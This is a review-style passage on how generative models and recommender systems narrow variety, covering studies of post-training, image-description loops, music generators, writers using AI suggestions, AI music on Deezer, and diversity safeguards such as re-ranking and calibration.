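Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested whether models lose the ability to depart from their default. They used questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that reflect opposite cultural values, such as putting the individual first or putting the group first. They trained copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to favour one side, and tested them on other questions throughout training.

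Supervised fine-tuning very quickly changed the models' default, so that they chose the trained side on nearly all the test questions, including those on subjects absent from the training. At first, they could still choose the other side when told to, but this ability declined as training went on and had almost disappeared in Llama by the end. Preference tuning had the same two effects, and the ability declined further when the penalty for moving away from the starting model was weaker.

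On most of the questions where a model failed to choose the requested side, it also failed to identify which answer matched that side. When Dierking and colleagues gave the Llama models a little extra training in identifying the two views, their success at following instructions rose from near zero to over 90%, while their default stayed largely the same. This suggests that the two failures are linked, though it doesn't establish that one causes the other. The experiment also shows that a model with a narrow default can still be able to give other answers.

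All the training in this experiment pushed models in one direction, and Dierking and colleagues don't present the experiment as a description of models that people use. The decline also came later when models answered in their own words. Some models that no longer picked the opposing answer from a list could still argue for it.

Schaeffer and colleagues reworded their requests to ask ordinary models for more original responses. In one version, the model was to act as a poet known for startling imagery, and in another, to avoid the metaphor that most language models would choose. With these requests, the most common idea's share of classifiable responses fell from 48% to about 35%. It isn't clear that the models also produced more ideas, because the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance, and the labelling model couldn't classify 39% to 45% of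 the responses.

A model asked for variety can also give a varied response, yet give much the same one to everyone. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) tested six models on a creativity task that asks for words as unrelated to one another as possible. On average, a model's ten most frequent words made up 25.5% of all the words it gave, and "galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" were among the most frequent in all three families of models.

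### Image models before and after preference tuning

*Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined the image generator FLUX before and after preference tuning. Its benchmark, DivGenBench, tests whether a model can produce variety on request, using 3,200 prompts that ask for different faces, artistic styles, layouts, or kinds of lighting and tone.

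The table compares the original FLUX with versions tuned by three existing methods, all using the same reward model. Lower scores for faces mean more variety. In the other columns, higher scores are better.

| Version | Likeness of faces | Styles | Layouts | Lighting and tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original FLUX | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| Tuned with DanceGRPO | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
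| Tuned with Flow-GRPO | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| Tuned with SRPO | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 |

Two of the methods reduced variety on every measure. Tuning with Flow-GRPO cut the score for variety of styles to a quarter of the original. Models tuned with either of the two methods lacked variety even when prompts called for it. They produced nearly identical faces for prompts that described different people, and kept their usual look when a prompt asked for a black-and-white image.

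Chen and colleagues trace the loss of variety to the reward model, which gives high scores to smooth, glossy images even when the prompt calls for something else. When they added a reward for matching the prompt, Flow-GRPO's score for styles rose from 0.044 to 0.133. Some of the loss therefore seems to have come from tuning that made the model more likely to ignore instructions.

The third method, SRPO, increased variety on every measure except lighting and tone, so preference tuning doesn't always reduce the variety of an image model's output. Chen and colleagues' own tuning method scored better than the original FLUX on all four measures, but they also designed the benchmark.

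### What happens when models run unattended

Outputs can also converge without any further training. In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) connected the image generator Stable Diffusion XL to LLaVA, a model that describes images. The generator made an image from a prompt, LLaVA described it in 50 words or fewer, and the description became the next prompt. They ran 700 loops of 100 rounds each, using 100 very different starting prompts and seven levels of randomness for the descriptions.

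Hintze and colleagues ran loops in which one model generated an image, another described it, and the description became the next prompt. One run began with a prime minister studying papers about a fragile peace deal and ended with a luxurious red room. The researchers sorted the final descriptions into 12 groups, including stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals and city streets at night, and called the result "visual elevator music". More randomness made each step less predictable but led to much the same kinds of image. In a further test, all sixteen combinations of four image generators and four describing models ended in clusters of similar images.

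The final images clearly share stock themes, but the number of groups, 12, doesn't measure how much variety the loop removed. When Hintze and colleagues analysed each level of randomness separately, the same method found about 15 to 20 groups. The combined set contains all of those images, so it can't have fewer distinct motifs than its parts. The lower number must come from sorting the images more coarsely. Some groups are also very broad, such as one for sports and action.

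Most people use an image generator for only a few rounds and keep their original request in view. If each round preserves a particular detail 95% of the time, the detail has only a 0.6% chance of surviving 100 rounds. A tendency that is barely noticeable in one image can therefore dominate the results of an unattended loop. The 50-word limit on descriptions probably sped up the loss of detail.

In *'Visual elevator music'*, Elgammal (2026), a computer scientist at Rutgers University, accepts that few people use the models this way, but regards the loop as a test of what the models preserve when nobody intervenes. Elgammal adds that online content increasingly passes through automated summaries, rankings and rewrites, and that people often choose from options a model has produced. This is a reason to study those systems, but the loop had no audience and nobody choosing images, so it gives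 little support to Elgammal's conclusion that cultural stagnation is "already happening".

Stories and pictures drift in a similar way when people pass them on from memory. Hintze and colleagues cite experiments in which stories become simpler and more conventional as one person retells them to the next. In experiments where people communicate through drawings, the drawings stay more varied when participants can respond to one another. A loop that runs without people has no such feedback, so adding a person who rejects dull images might change the outcome considerably.

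### Music generators

Measurements of music generators are scarcer. Keating, Schaffer and colleagues (2026) describe *MADlibs* as the first empirical study of what such models can output. They tested three open text-to-music models, MusicGen, ACE-Step and DiffRhythm. They built prompts in five ways, ranging from leaving them blank to filling sentence patterns with random musical words, and generated 10,000 instrumental clips for each combination of model and method. They compared the clips with 10,000 human-made tracks from a public collection, using software to estimate features such as key, tempo, instruments and changes in loudness.

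Keating and colleagues report that the models' output covered a narrower range than the human-made music. Among other problems, the models tended to default to certain tempos, failed to produce silences and overused standard band line-ups. Each model had its own habits, so using several would add some variety. The human-made collection probably differs from commercial music too. Keating and colleagues assume, without testing it, that commercial music is more varied. If they are right, their comparison understates how narrow the models are.

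They also conclude that the choice of model affects the music more than the prompt does. But their test compares the overall mix of clips from each way of building prompts, so it doesn't show whether a model follows a particular request. If two sets of prompts each ask for fast music half the time, a model that obeys every prompt will produce the same mix of tempos for both. The prompts would then seem to have no effect, even though each one determined its clip's tempo.

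A smaller test looked at whether more detailed prompts make the output more varied. *VidTune* (2026) describes a tool for making video soundtracks that uses a language model to expand a user's prompt into several different ones. Across 20 prompts and 160 tracks, the expanded prompts did not significantly increase variety overall. There were signs of an increase when the original prompt was short, such as a request for lively, busy music. Long prompts already specified the style, tempo and instruments, which left less room for variation.

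Neither study compares a music generator before and after preference tuning, so they can't show whether the narrow range comes from people's pooled preferences, the music in the training data or the design of the models.

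## Experiments with people who use generative models

People working with a generative model can reject, edit or redirect its output, so narrow default output doesn't have to lead to narrow work. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 results from 19 studies that compared people working with and without generative AI, and found that those who used AI produced more similar work. A conference paper on the same analysis, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports an average effect of 0.334 standard deviations. If scores in both groups are normally distributed with equal spread, a randomly chosen score from the AI group would show more similarity than one from the other group about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

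The effect was stronger when people had to solve a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport, than when almost any answer would do, such as when naming a creative use for a paperclip. A defined problem has fewer good answers, so people may rely more on the ones the model suggests. *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) found no strong evidence that the effect differed between the open-ended tasks, writing and visual art.

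Studies that find an effect are more likely to be published, which can inflate an average. De Rooij and Biskjaer conclude that this bias doesn't explain their result, but with only 19 studies, tests for it can easily miss it. Some of the evidence comes from outside the laboratory, where essays and artworks became slightly less varied after AI tools spread, but other things may have changed over the same years. Most of the studies concern text, and Dolan reports that few cover tools for composing music.

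### Better stories that are more alike

An influential early experiment found that AI can improve individual stories while making them less varied as a group. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. They randomly assigned each writer to work alone, with the option of one three-sentence idea from GPT-4, or with the option of up to five. Most writers who had the option used it. Another 600 people then rated six stories each, without knowing that some writers had been offered AI ideas. The table shows how stories by writers offered AI ideas differed from stories by those who worked alone.

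| | One AI idea | Up to five AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness, including suitability for publication | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Likeness to the group's other stories, on a 100-point scale | +0.87 | +0.72 |

Readers also enjoyed the stories more when the writer had access to AI ideas. The improvements came mainly from writers who had scored low on a creativity test beforehand, while the highest scorers gained little or nothing.

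The increase in likeness, though less than one point, was about a tenth of the 8.1-point range in scores among stories that people wrote alone. Stories in the AI groups were also closer to GPT-4's ideas. Offering writers five ideas instead of one did little to restore variety, perhaps because all the ideas came from the same model.

Readers rated each story separately, so their ratings couldn't reflect a loss of variety across the set. Preference tuning has the same weakness, because raters compare individual outputs. Unlike the competing producers in Raghavan's model, the writers had no financial reason to make their work different from one another's. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *The Hidden Cost of AI-Assisted Creativity* describes later experiments, including caption contests and collaborative storytelling, in which AI again improved individual work but narrowed the range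 of work across the group.

### Suggestions that people didn't ask for

Doshi and Hauser's writers chose whether to request an idea, but many email programs and word processors offer AI text as people type. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) tested how such suggestions affect people from different cultures. The researchers recruited 60 people from India and 58 from the United States who had each lived only in that country. Everyone wrote in English about their favourite food, public figure and festival, and wrote an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers randomly chose 65 participants to see suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o, which they could accept by pressing a key.

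The average cosine similarity between an Indian's text and an American's text on the same topic was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them. Texts from the same country also became more alike, but by a smaller amount.

Agarwal and colleagues compared people who had suggestions in one country with people who wrote unaided in the other, to see how far each group had moved towards the other. Suggestions brought Indian writers 0.22 standard deviations closer to Americans' unaided style, and Americans 0.12 closer to Indians'. The difference is suggestive, but the researchers don't report testing whether it could be due to chance. Their tests of similarity also treat thousands of pairs of texts as independent, although only 118 people wrote them, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

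Another test gives clearer evidence that national differences shrank. The researchers trained a simple program to identify a writer's country from the text. It was right 90.6% of the time for people who wrote unaided and 83.5% of the time for those with suggestions. For the emails alone, which didn't ask about dishes or festivals, those figures were 82.9% and 60%. Always guessing "India" would have been right 55% of the time for the group with suggestions, because 36 of its 65 members were Indian.

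Some convergence was almost inevitable, because a single model wrote much of the text. Its suggestions made up 53% of the characters in the Indian writers' texts and 42% in the Americans'. The experiment didn't test whether anyone wrote differently afterwards without help.

As with some recommenders, variety rose in one respect and fell in another. With suggestions, the Indian writers used a wider range of words in each text, which brought them level with the Americans, but some of their descriptions became more generic. In one of the researchers' examples, a person writing about the festival of Diwali without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Lakshmi, while a person with suggestions wrote about family gatherings and gifts.

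Participants also wrote about their favourites, which are closer to taste than writing style is. GPT-4o always suggested pizza or sushi as the first food and Christmas as the first festival. The table shows what the Indian participants wrote about.

| Indian participants who chose | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 0 of 24 | 3 of 36 |
| Christmas | 3 of 24 | 5 of 36 |
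| An Indian public figure | 13 of 24 | 16 of 36 |

These differences are too small to show that suggestions changed anyone's choice. If three of the 60 people would have chosen sushi anyway, random assignment would put all three in the group with suggestions about 21% of the time. No Indian participant with suggestions ended up writing about the first public figure that GPT-4o proposed. Most people seem to have kept their own favourites, but the suggestions changed how they described them.

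### When AI ideas add variety

Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2024), in *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, found that seeing AI ideas without using AI themselves made a group's ideas more varied. The 844 volunteers had to think of a creative use for an everyday object, such as a tyre or a shoe, after reading six examples. In the comparison group, all six came from earlier participants. In the other groups, ideas from ChatGPT replaced a few or many of these, with or without a label saying they came from AI.

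Each person's idea then became an example for the next people in the same group, in chains of 20. When people saw only one another's ideas, their own became more alike as the chain went on. When many of the examples came from AI, this didn't happen, and the estimated trend was slightly towards more variety. Variety across all submitted ideas was also higher with many AI examples than with none. A few AI examples had little effect. The AI examples didn't change how creative the individual ideas were, according to a model trained to imitate human ratings.

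This seems to contradict Doshi and Hauser's result, but the two studies used different baselines. Doshi and Hauser's comparison group wrote without seeing anyone else's ideas, while the comparison group in this study saw six ideas from other people and began to converge on them. A group that sees AI ideas could therefore produce more varied ideas than people who copy one another, but less varied than people who work alone.

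The extra variety may not have depended on AI. ChatGPT's ideas came from outside the chain, so they interrupted the cycle in which people built on the same few examples. Ideas from a separate group of people might have worked just as well, but the experiment didn't test this.

How people used the AI probably mattered too. In the experiment by Ashkinaze and colleagues, participants only read the AI's ideas and had to think of their own. In another experiment with the same kind of task, participants used ChatGPT to produce their answers, which became more alike.

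### After people stop using AI

*When ChatGPT is gone* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) followed 61 university students for a week. Everyone worked unaided on the first day. For the next five days, 31 students used ChatGPT and the other 30 did not. Everyone worked unaided again on the last day and a month later, when they listed uses for a sponge. The table shows how similar the ideas within each group were, on average, when students listed uses for objects.

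| | Group that never used ChatGPT | Group that used it on days 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Days 2 to 6, average | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| Day 7 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Day 30 | 0.33 | 0.39 |

The ChatGPT group did better on creative tasks while it had access, but the advantage largely disappeared afterwards. The group's ideas were still more alike on day 30, which Liu and colleagues interpret as a lasting effect of using ChatGPT.

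The evidence for this is thin. Most of the difference had disappeared by day 7, and it is hard to see why an effect of using ChatGPT would then double by day 30. The groups are small, and each person's ideas are used in many comparisons, so a few people with ordinary ideas about sponges could raise the average. Students in the ChatGPT group may also have kept using it during those three weeks, in which case the difference on day 30 would partly reflect recent use.

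De Rooij and Biskjaer also found signs that the effect carries over to later tasks, but only a few studies had tested this. Even if the effect does carry over, people may just have learned what kind of answer ChatGPT gives, and they could repeat it without liking it any better.

### Words that spread into speech

People can paste a model's words into an essay without adopting them, but this is harder in conversation. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, therefore looked for words that ChatGPT uses unusually often in 824,634 podcast episodes that appeared to be unscripted. They compared the use of each word with that of a weighted mix of other words whose use had followed a similar path before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

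Between 13 and 18 months after the release, the share of science and technology podcast episodes containing "delve" was 44% higher than this comparison predicted. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common than predicted and 8 became less common. Across all kinds of podcast, however, "delve" rose by only about 9%, and it fell slightly in sports podcasts.

The use of "delve" in science and technology podcasts rose but then fell, and by the final six months of the data it was 15% below the predicted level. Yakura and colleagues point out that the decline began around the time a newer model became available for free and people were learning to recognize "delve" as a sign of AI writing. Other words, including "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", remained more common.

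This is good evidence that a model can influence how people speak, but it doesn't show that speech became more uniform, because Yakura and colleagues tracked how often people used particular words, not how varied their speech was overall. Suppose 90 of 100 speakers say "explore" and 10 say "delve". If four of them switch to "delve", the chance that two speakers use the same word falls from 82% to 76%. Speech would become less varied only if a favoured word went on to displace the alternatives, or if people adopted the same words across many topics.

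The researchers also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot used one of two words for the same thing, such as "mug" or "cup", chosen at random. After three minutes of unrelated tasks, people described new pictures without the chatbot. They used its word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. When then asked which expression they preferred, they chose the chatbot's word in 63% of cases.

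That last choice is the closest any of these experiments comes to detecting a change in preference. But participants made it only minutes after the game, and a slight preference for "mug" over "cup" is very different from a taste in music or fiction. People also pick up words from one another, and no one in this experiment played with a human partner, so it can't show whether a chatbot has more influence than a person would.

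### How much generated music people hear

Generated work could also change the taste of people who never use a model. None of the experiments above tested this by exposing people to generated music, stories or images and measuring what they liked some time later. The research on familiarity and liking suggests that such exposure could change people's taste if they encounter enough generated work.

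Deezer uses software to detect tracks made entirely by AI and has published figures on how much of this music people encounter on its platform. The latest figures are in its announcement, *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). Earlier figures are in Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer* and *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud*, and in Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026).

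| | AI tracks uploaded per day | Share of uploads | Share of streams | Fraudulent share of those streams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Over 50,000 | 34% | About 0.5% | Up to 70% |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | 1% to 3% | Up to 85% in 2025 |
| Spring 2026 | Not given | 44% | Under 3% | Most |
| October 2026 | Nearly 90,000 | Over 50% on peak days | 1% to 3% | Up to 85% in 2025 |

Uploads show how much the works on offer have changed, but only listening can affect taste. Fraudulent streams probably come from bots that play tracks to collect royalties, so they don't count as listening. If 85% of the streams of AI tracks are fraudulent, people's listening to those tracks makes up between 0.15% and 0.45% of all streams on Deezer. At that rate, someone who made 5,900 plays a year, the average among the subscribers Villermet and colleagues studied, would play AI tracks 9 to 27 times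 a year. The true number may be higher, because 85% is Deezer's upper figure and describes 2025.

*Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that about 57% of the more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026 already had at least one AI track in their playlists. That share can be high even when AI tracks are rare. If one song in 500 is AI-generated and these songs are spread at random, 57% of people with about 420 songs in their playlists would have at least one. Most people could therefore have some AI music in their collections while hardly ever hearing it.

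Many listeners may not know that their playlists include AI-generated music. In the same survey, which Ipsos conducted in eight countries, 74% of streaming users thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music. The survey and the playlist data cover different people, so they don't show how many of these users were wrong.

Deezer's figures may not apply to other services. Deezer excludes the AI tracks it detects from its recommendations, so its users mostly hear them through searches, links or other users' playlists. People could hear far more of these tracks on a service that recommends them. Deezer also sells its detection software, which gives it a commercial interest in drawing attention to the problem. Its figures leave out AI tracks that the software misses, as well as songs that people made with some help from AI, which may reach much larger audiences.

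So far, people's attitudes to AI music have become less favourable as the supply has grown. Michigan Public reports that a survey by Luminate, an entertainment data company, found that interest fell between May and November 2025. In the Ipsos survey, the share of streaming users who would listen to a fully AI-generated song out of curiosity fell from 66% in 2025 to 61% in 2026. These surveys measure attitudes to AI music as a category, which may not match how people react to a song when they don't know who or what made it. In a blind test for the 2025 Ipsos survey, 97% of people couldn't tell two AI songs from a human one. Someone who objects to AI music could therefore come to like a generated song, believing a person made it.

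## Safeguards tested in recommender systems

Most tests of safeguards for recommenders use records of past behaviour. Researchers hide part of each person's history, make recommendations from the rest, and count how many of the hidden items appear among them. These offline tests show what a recommender would suggest with the safeguard in place and how well those suggestions match what people had already chosen. A service has to try the safeguard on real users to find out whether it changes what they choose.

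### Re-ranking for variety

A recommender that scores each song separately can fill a list with songs that are almost the same. Re-ranking takes the highest-scoring songs and builds a new list from them, one place at a time. At each step, it adds the song with the highest value of

$$(1-\lambda) \times \text{relevance} - \lambda \times \text{similarity to the closest song already listed}$$

The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much variety counts. For example, a listener's candidates might be two rock songs with relevance scores of 0.9 and 0.8 and a jazz song with a score of 0.6. The similarity between the rock songs is 0.9, and the similarity between the jazz song and either of them is 0.1. The first rock song ranks first. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, the second rock song scores −0.05 and the jazz song 0.25, so the jazz song comes next. In a two-song list, this lowers total relevance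 from 1.7 to 1.5. With $\lambda$ below 0.2, the second rock song would rank second.

Re-ranking doesn't necessarily increase collective diversity. If a service adds the same jazz hit to every rock fan's list, each list becomes more varied, but the hit gains a larger audience.

*Enhancing diversity in news recommendations increases click-through rates* (2026) describes a live test of three methods for making recommendations more varied on a large news service. One method was interleaving, which mixes items from different lists. The other two made the articles in a list less similar, with one measuring similarity by the articles' distinctive words and the other using a language model. As the title states, people clicked on a larger share of what they saw. More variety therefore doesn't always reduce engagement, but a higher click rate doesn't show that individual readers covered a wider range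 of subjects.

### Less popular and less familiar songs on Spotify

Variety is riskier when a service plays one song after another, because a listener can't ignore an unwelcome song as easily as an item in a list. *Sequential Modelling with Applications to Music Recommendation, Fact-Checking, and Speed Reading* (Hansen, 2021) includes a study of this problem, conducted with Spotify researchers. They used two months of listening by a million users and counted a song as relevant if the user didn't skip it. Skipping was not correlated with a song's popularity, but users were less likely to skip songs that resembled their past listening. This suggests that a service could play less popular songs with few extra skips, but that unfamiliar songs are riskier.

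Hansen and colleagues compared four ways to favour songs that were less popular or less like a user's past listening:

- adding a bonus for such songs to each song's score
- choosing songs that differ widely in popularity or familiarity
- picking each song at random from either a list ranked by relevance or a list ranked by diversity
- training the system by reinforcement learning, with a bonus for such songs only if the user plays them

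The table compares each method, at its strongest reported setting, with a system trained only for relevance. The hit rate is the share of recommended songs that users didn't skip. Hansen and colleagues ran separate tests for popularity and for similarity to past listening.

| Method | Popularity | Hit rate | Similarity to past listening | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus in the score | −16.6% | −2.2% | −16.8% | −2.9% |
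| Wide range | −10.5% | −2.7% | −3.5% | −0.7% |
| Two lists | −22.3% | −4.0% | −12.7% | −4.5% |
| Bonus in training | −16.1% | −1.5% | −10.8% | −1.1% |

Adding the bonus during training reduced the popularity of recommended items with the smallest trade-off. Adding the bonus to the score, a simpler method, reduced similarity about as well as the training bonus did and could reduce it further.

These losses may be larger than they look. Hansen notes that gains of 2% to 3% in such offline measures have led to gains of more than 10% in online measures of satisfaction. If offline losses are magnified in the same way, a 2% drop in the hit rate would matter to a service.

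The test didn't change what anyone heard, although the study's title refers to "shifting consumption". For each listening session, the methods chose ten songs from those Spotify had already recommended during that session. Hansen and colleagues assumed that people would skip the same songs regardless of their order.

### A live test of more varied recommendations

*The Impact of a More Diversified Recommender System on Digital Platforms* reports a large field experiment on video recommendations at a leading music-streaming service (listed in Chen, 2026). Chen, Chan, Zhang and industry collaborators randomly assigned users to the standard algorithm or to a version that recommended more varied videos. They presented the work at several conferences in 2023.

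Across all users, more varied recommendations didn't make consumption more varied, and they slightly reduced the number of days on which people clicked. But among active users, who account for most of the service's use, the diversity of consumption rose by 0.55% for every 1% increase in the diversity of recommendations, and they consumed as much as before.

Chen and colleagues link this to the system's more accurate predictions of active users' preferences. A recommender with a long history of a person's activity has a better chance of finding an unfamiliar video that the person will like. For a newcomer, a varied list may be little better than a random one. Chen and colleagues therefore advise services to diversify recommendations mainly for active users.

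Chen and colleagues' results are the best evidence here that a safeguard can change consumption, but they also show that consumption can change much less than the recommendations do. In the Netflix experiment, concentration also fell more in recommendations than in viewing. Chen and colleagues' results concern the variety of each person's consumption, so they don't show whether the whole audience spread out over more videos or whether anyone's taste changed. In the 12-week study of electronic music, more varied sessions had no detectable effect on people's openness to the genre.

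### Calibration

Calibration makes the mix of recommendations match the mix in a user's own history. *Calibrated Recommendations* (Steck, 2018) shows why a system optimized only for accuracy doesn't do this by itself. Its examples use films, but the argument also applies to music.

Suppose 70% of a listener's plays are rock and 30% are jazz, and the service has no other information about what the listener will play next. If it always recommends rock, it will be right 70% of the time. If it recommends rock 70% of the time and jazz 30%, it will be right only $0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3$, or 58%, of the time. The most accurate list of ten therefore has ten rock songs.

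If a listener plays 70% rock and 30% jazz, a list of ten recommendations may leave out jazz even when the system has data on individual songs. In a public set of film ratings, Steck found that people were about 2.1 times as likely to play the top film in a genre as the tenth. If the same were true of songs, and the top song in each genre had the same share of that genre's plays, the tenth rock song would score 0.7/2.1, or 0.33, and the top jazz song would score 0.30. Rock would still take all ten places.

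Steck's remedy is to re-rank the list with a penalty for departing from the user's mix. If genre $g$ makes up a share $p(g)$ of the user's history and $q(g)$ of the list, the method chooses the list that maximizes

$$(1-\lambda) \times \text{total score} - \lambda \sum_g p(g) \ln\frac{p(g)}{q(g)}$$

The sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which also appears in preference tuning. Steck adjusts $q$ slightly so that the penalty stays finite when a genre is missing. For the listener above, the penalty on a ten-song list is 0 with three jazz songs, 0.03 with two, 0.15 with one and 1.13 with none. The penalty therefore rises most sharply when a minor interest disappears from the list entirely.

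Steck tested it on about ten million film choices by 140,000 people. The table shows the average penalty and the recall, which is the share of a person's hidden films that appeared in the list.

| Weight on calibration ($\lambda$) | Penalty, 10 films | Recall, 10 films | Penalty, 50 films | Recall, 50 films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.677 | 0.209 | 0.185 | 0.464 |
| 0.5 | 0.274 | 0.199 | 0.141 | 0.464 |
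| 0.9 | 0.084 | 0.146 | 0.061 | 0.460 |
| 0.99 | 0.054 | 0.090 | 0.009 | 0.417 |

Moderate calibration reduces accuracy only slightly. Strong calibration reduces it substantially in a short list but much less in a long one, which has room for minor interests alongside the main one.

A calibrated list is only as varied as the user's history. Someone who has played only rock will get only rock, and calibration can make that person's recommendations less varied, as Corrêa da Silva and Jannach (2025) note in *Calibrated Recommendations*, a survey of 53 papers that has the same main title as Steck's paper. If the service's recommendations narrowed the user's history, calibration preserves the narrowing. Steck suggests mixing other genres into the target. With four genres and a fifth of the target spread evenly over them, a mix of 70% rock and 30% jazz becomes 61% rock, 29% jazz and 5% each of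 the other two.

Calibrating by genre also does not determine which songs fill each genre's share. Every listener due three jazz songs could get the same three, so the method protects diversity within each listener's recommendations but not necessarily across listeners.

Almost all the evidence on calibration is about what systems recommend. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach found that 88% of the papers they reviewed relied on offline tests, 8% used studies with participants, and only one reported a live experiment. Most of the papers used film data. Offline tests may overstate how much calibration reduces accuracy, since they count a recommendation as a mistake if a person never played the item, even if that person never had the chance to.

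### Matching each person's appetite for hits

The same idea can apply to popularity. In *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences*, Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues (2026) compare the popularity of each user's recommendations with the popularity of what that user chose before. If half of the songs in a person's history have fewer than 500 plays, for example, then half of the recommended songs should too. All of the authors worked at Amazon Music, one as an intern.

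SPREE adjusts a recommender without retraining it. It first runs the recommender on two sets of artificial histories, one containing only popular items and the other only niche items. The average difference in the model's internal activity between the two sets gives a direction that represents popularity. A second, simpler model then estimates how much too popular or too obscure each user's recommendations are for that user, and SPREE shifts the recommender's internal activity in the opposite direction by a matching amount.

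Offline tests of SPREE used two sets of film ratings, a set of beer reviews and records of places people visited in Tokyo. SPREE reduced the mismatch between users' histories and their recommendations by 4% to 16% with settings that kept the loss of ranking quality to 10% or less. The alternative of pushing every user towards niche items more than doubled the mismatch on two of the datasets.

Matching recommendations more closely to users' tastes doesn't necessarily reduce the attention hits get. SPREE gave some users more popular items and others less popular ones. The typical popularity of recommendations hardly changed on the two sets of film ratings, but it rose by about 5% for places in Tokyo and by roughly a quarter for beers. On three of the four datasets, the original recommender tended to suggest less popular items than people had chosen, so matching those users more closely would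 mean showing them more hits. The method could help a fan of obscure music whose recommendations are too mainstream, but it isn't designed to reduce concentration across the audience.

### Exploration

A recommender has little data on a new or obscure song, so if it always picks the song with the best record, it may never find out that people like another one. Exploration deliberately shows some uncertain items to gather data. One common approach adds a bonus that shrinks as the data accumulate. If people have finished a share $\hat{m}$ of a song's $n$ plays, a simple version gives the song the score

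$$\hat{m} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Suppose people have finished song A in 500 of 1,000 plays and song B in one of four. Song A scores 0.53 and song B scores 0.75, so the service tries B. If people have finished B in six of 20 plays when the service next checks, its score is 0.52 and the service returns to A. The test has resulted in about three fewer finished plays, because people finished B in five of the 16 extra plays and would have finished A in about eight. If people had finished B in 12 of the 20 plays, its score would be 0.82, and the service would have discovered a song it would otherwise have missed.

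Exploration gives obscure songs a chance to overcome popularity bias, but it doesn't keep recommendations varied indefinitely. Once the service is confident about which songs do best, it can recommend mostly those. A few trial plays also aren't enough in Knight's model, where people need time to grow to like an unfamiliar genre.

*Interactive Content Diversity and User Exploration in Online Movie Recommenders* (2023) cites evidence from M. Chen and colleagues (2021) that exploration can improve people's long-term experience of a recommender. This doesn't establish that exploration makes a whole audience's choices more varied.

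### Correcting for the system's own influence

When a recommender system retrains on plays that it prompted, the data can reflect what it showed people as well as what they prefer. One correction divides each song's plays by the probability that the system showed the song. Suppose a service shows song A to 800 of 1,000 randomly chosen listeners and song B to 100. Eighty people play A and 20 play B. Before the correction, A has four times as many plays as B. After it, A has 80/0.8, or 100 plays, and B has 20/0.1, or 200. These are the plays we would expect if the service had shown both songs to all 1,000 listeners.

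Correcting for how likely the system was to show each song requires a record of those probabilities. Every song must also have some chance of appearing, so the correction works best alongside exploration. Hansen couldn't use methods of this kind because the Spotify data didn't include the probabilities. Rarely shown songs also make the estimates erratic, because a single play of a song that had a one in 1,000 chance of appearing counts as 1,000 plays.

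Other corrections are built into the model. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach describe one, DecRS by Wang and colleagues, which uses a diagram of causes and effects to adjust for factors that lead a recommender to amplify a user's main interests. The simulation by Chaney and colleagues gives a reason to try such corrections, but showing that they change what real audiences consume would require a live comparison over many rounds of retraining.

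### Measuring slow changes

A service usually tests each update against the previous version, so it can miss a slow loss of diversity. Suppose each of 50 updates reduces collective diversity by 0.2%. The individual tests might not detect such a small change, but together the updates would reduce diversity by about 9.5%.

A service can measure the total effect of its updates with a long-running holdback group, a random set of users who stay on an old or simple recommender for months or years while everyone else gets the updates. Netflix's 60-day experiment worked this way. Users in the holdback group may get a worse service. The comparison can also miss part of the effect, because the old recommender may still learn from choices that the new one influenced. A service could train the old recommender only on the holdback group's data, but it would then have less data to learn from.

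Holdback groups don't prevent homogenization unless the service measures it and acts on the results. If the service measures only individual diversity, a harmful update could look like an improvement. For example, adding the same jazz hit to everyone's list could make each list more varied while making the lists more alike. Services therefore need to track individual diversity, collective diversity and user similarity. Pappalardo and colleagues also distinguish item-level diversity, or how varied an item's audience is. A song that reaches only teenagers in one city scores lower on this measure than one with the same number of listeners of all ages.

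The measure a service optimizes also matters. Netflix's experiments focused on keeping members and on medium-term engagement, according to *The Netflix Recommender System* (Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, 2015). Anderson and colleagues describe a tension between recommending what people will enjoy now and keeping their listening diverse over time. A service that judges its recommender by whether people stay has more reason to accept a small short-term loss of clicks, like the one Chen and colleagues found.

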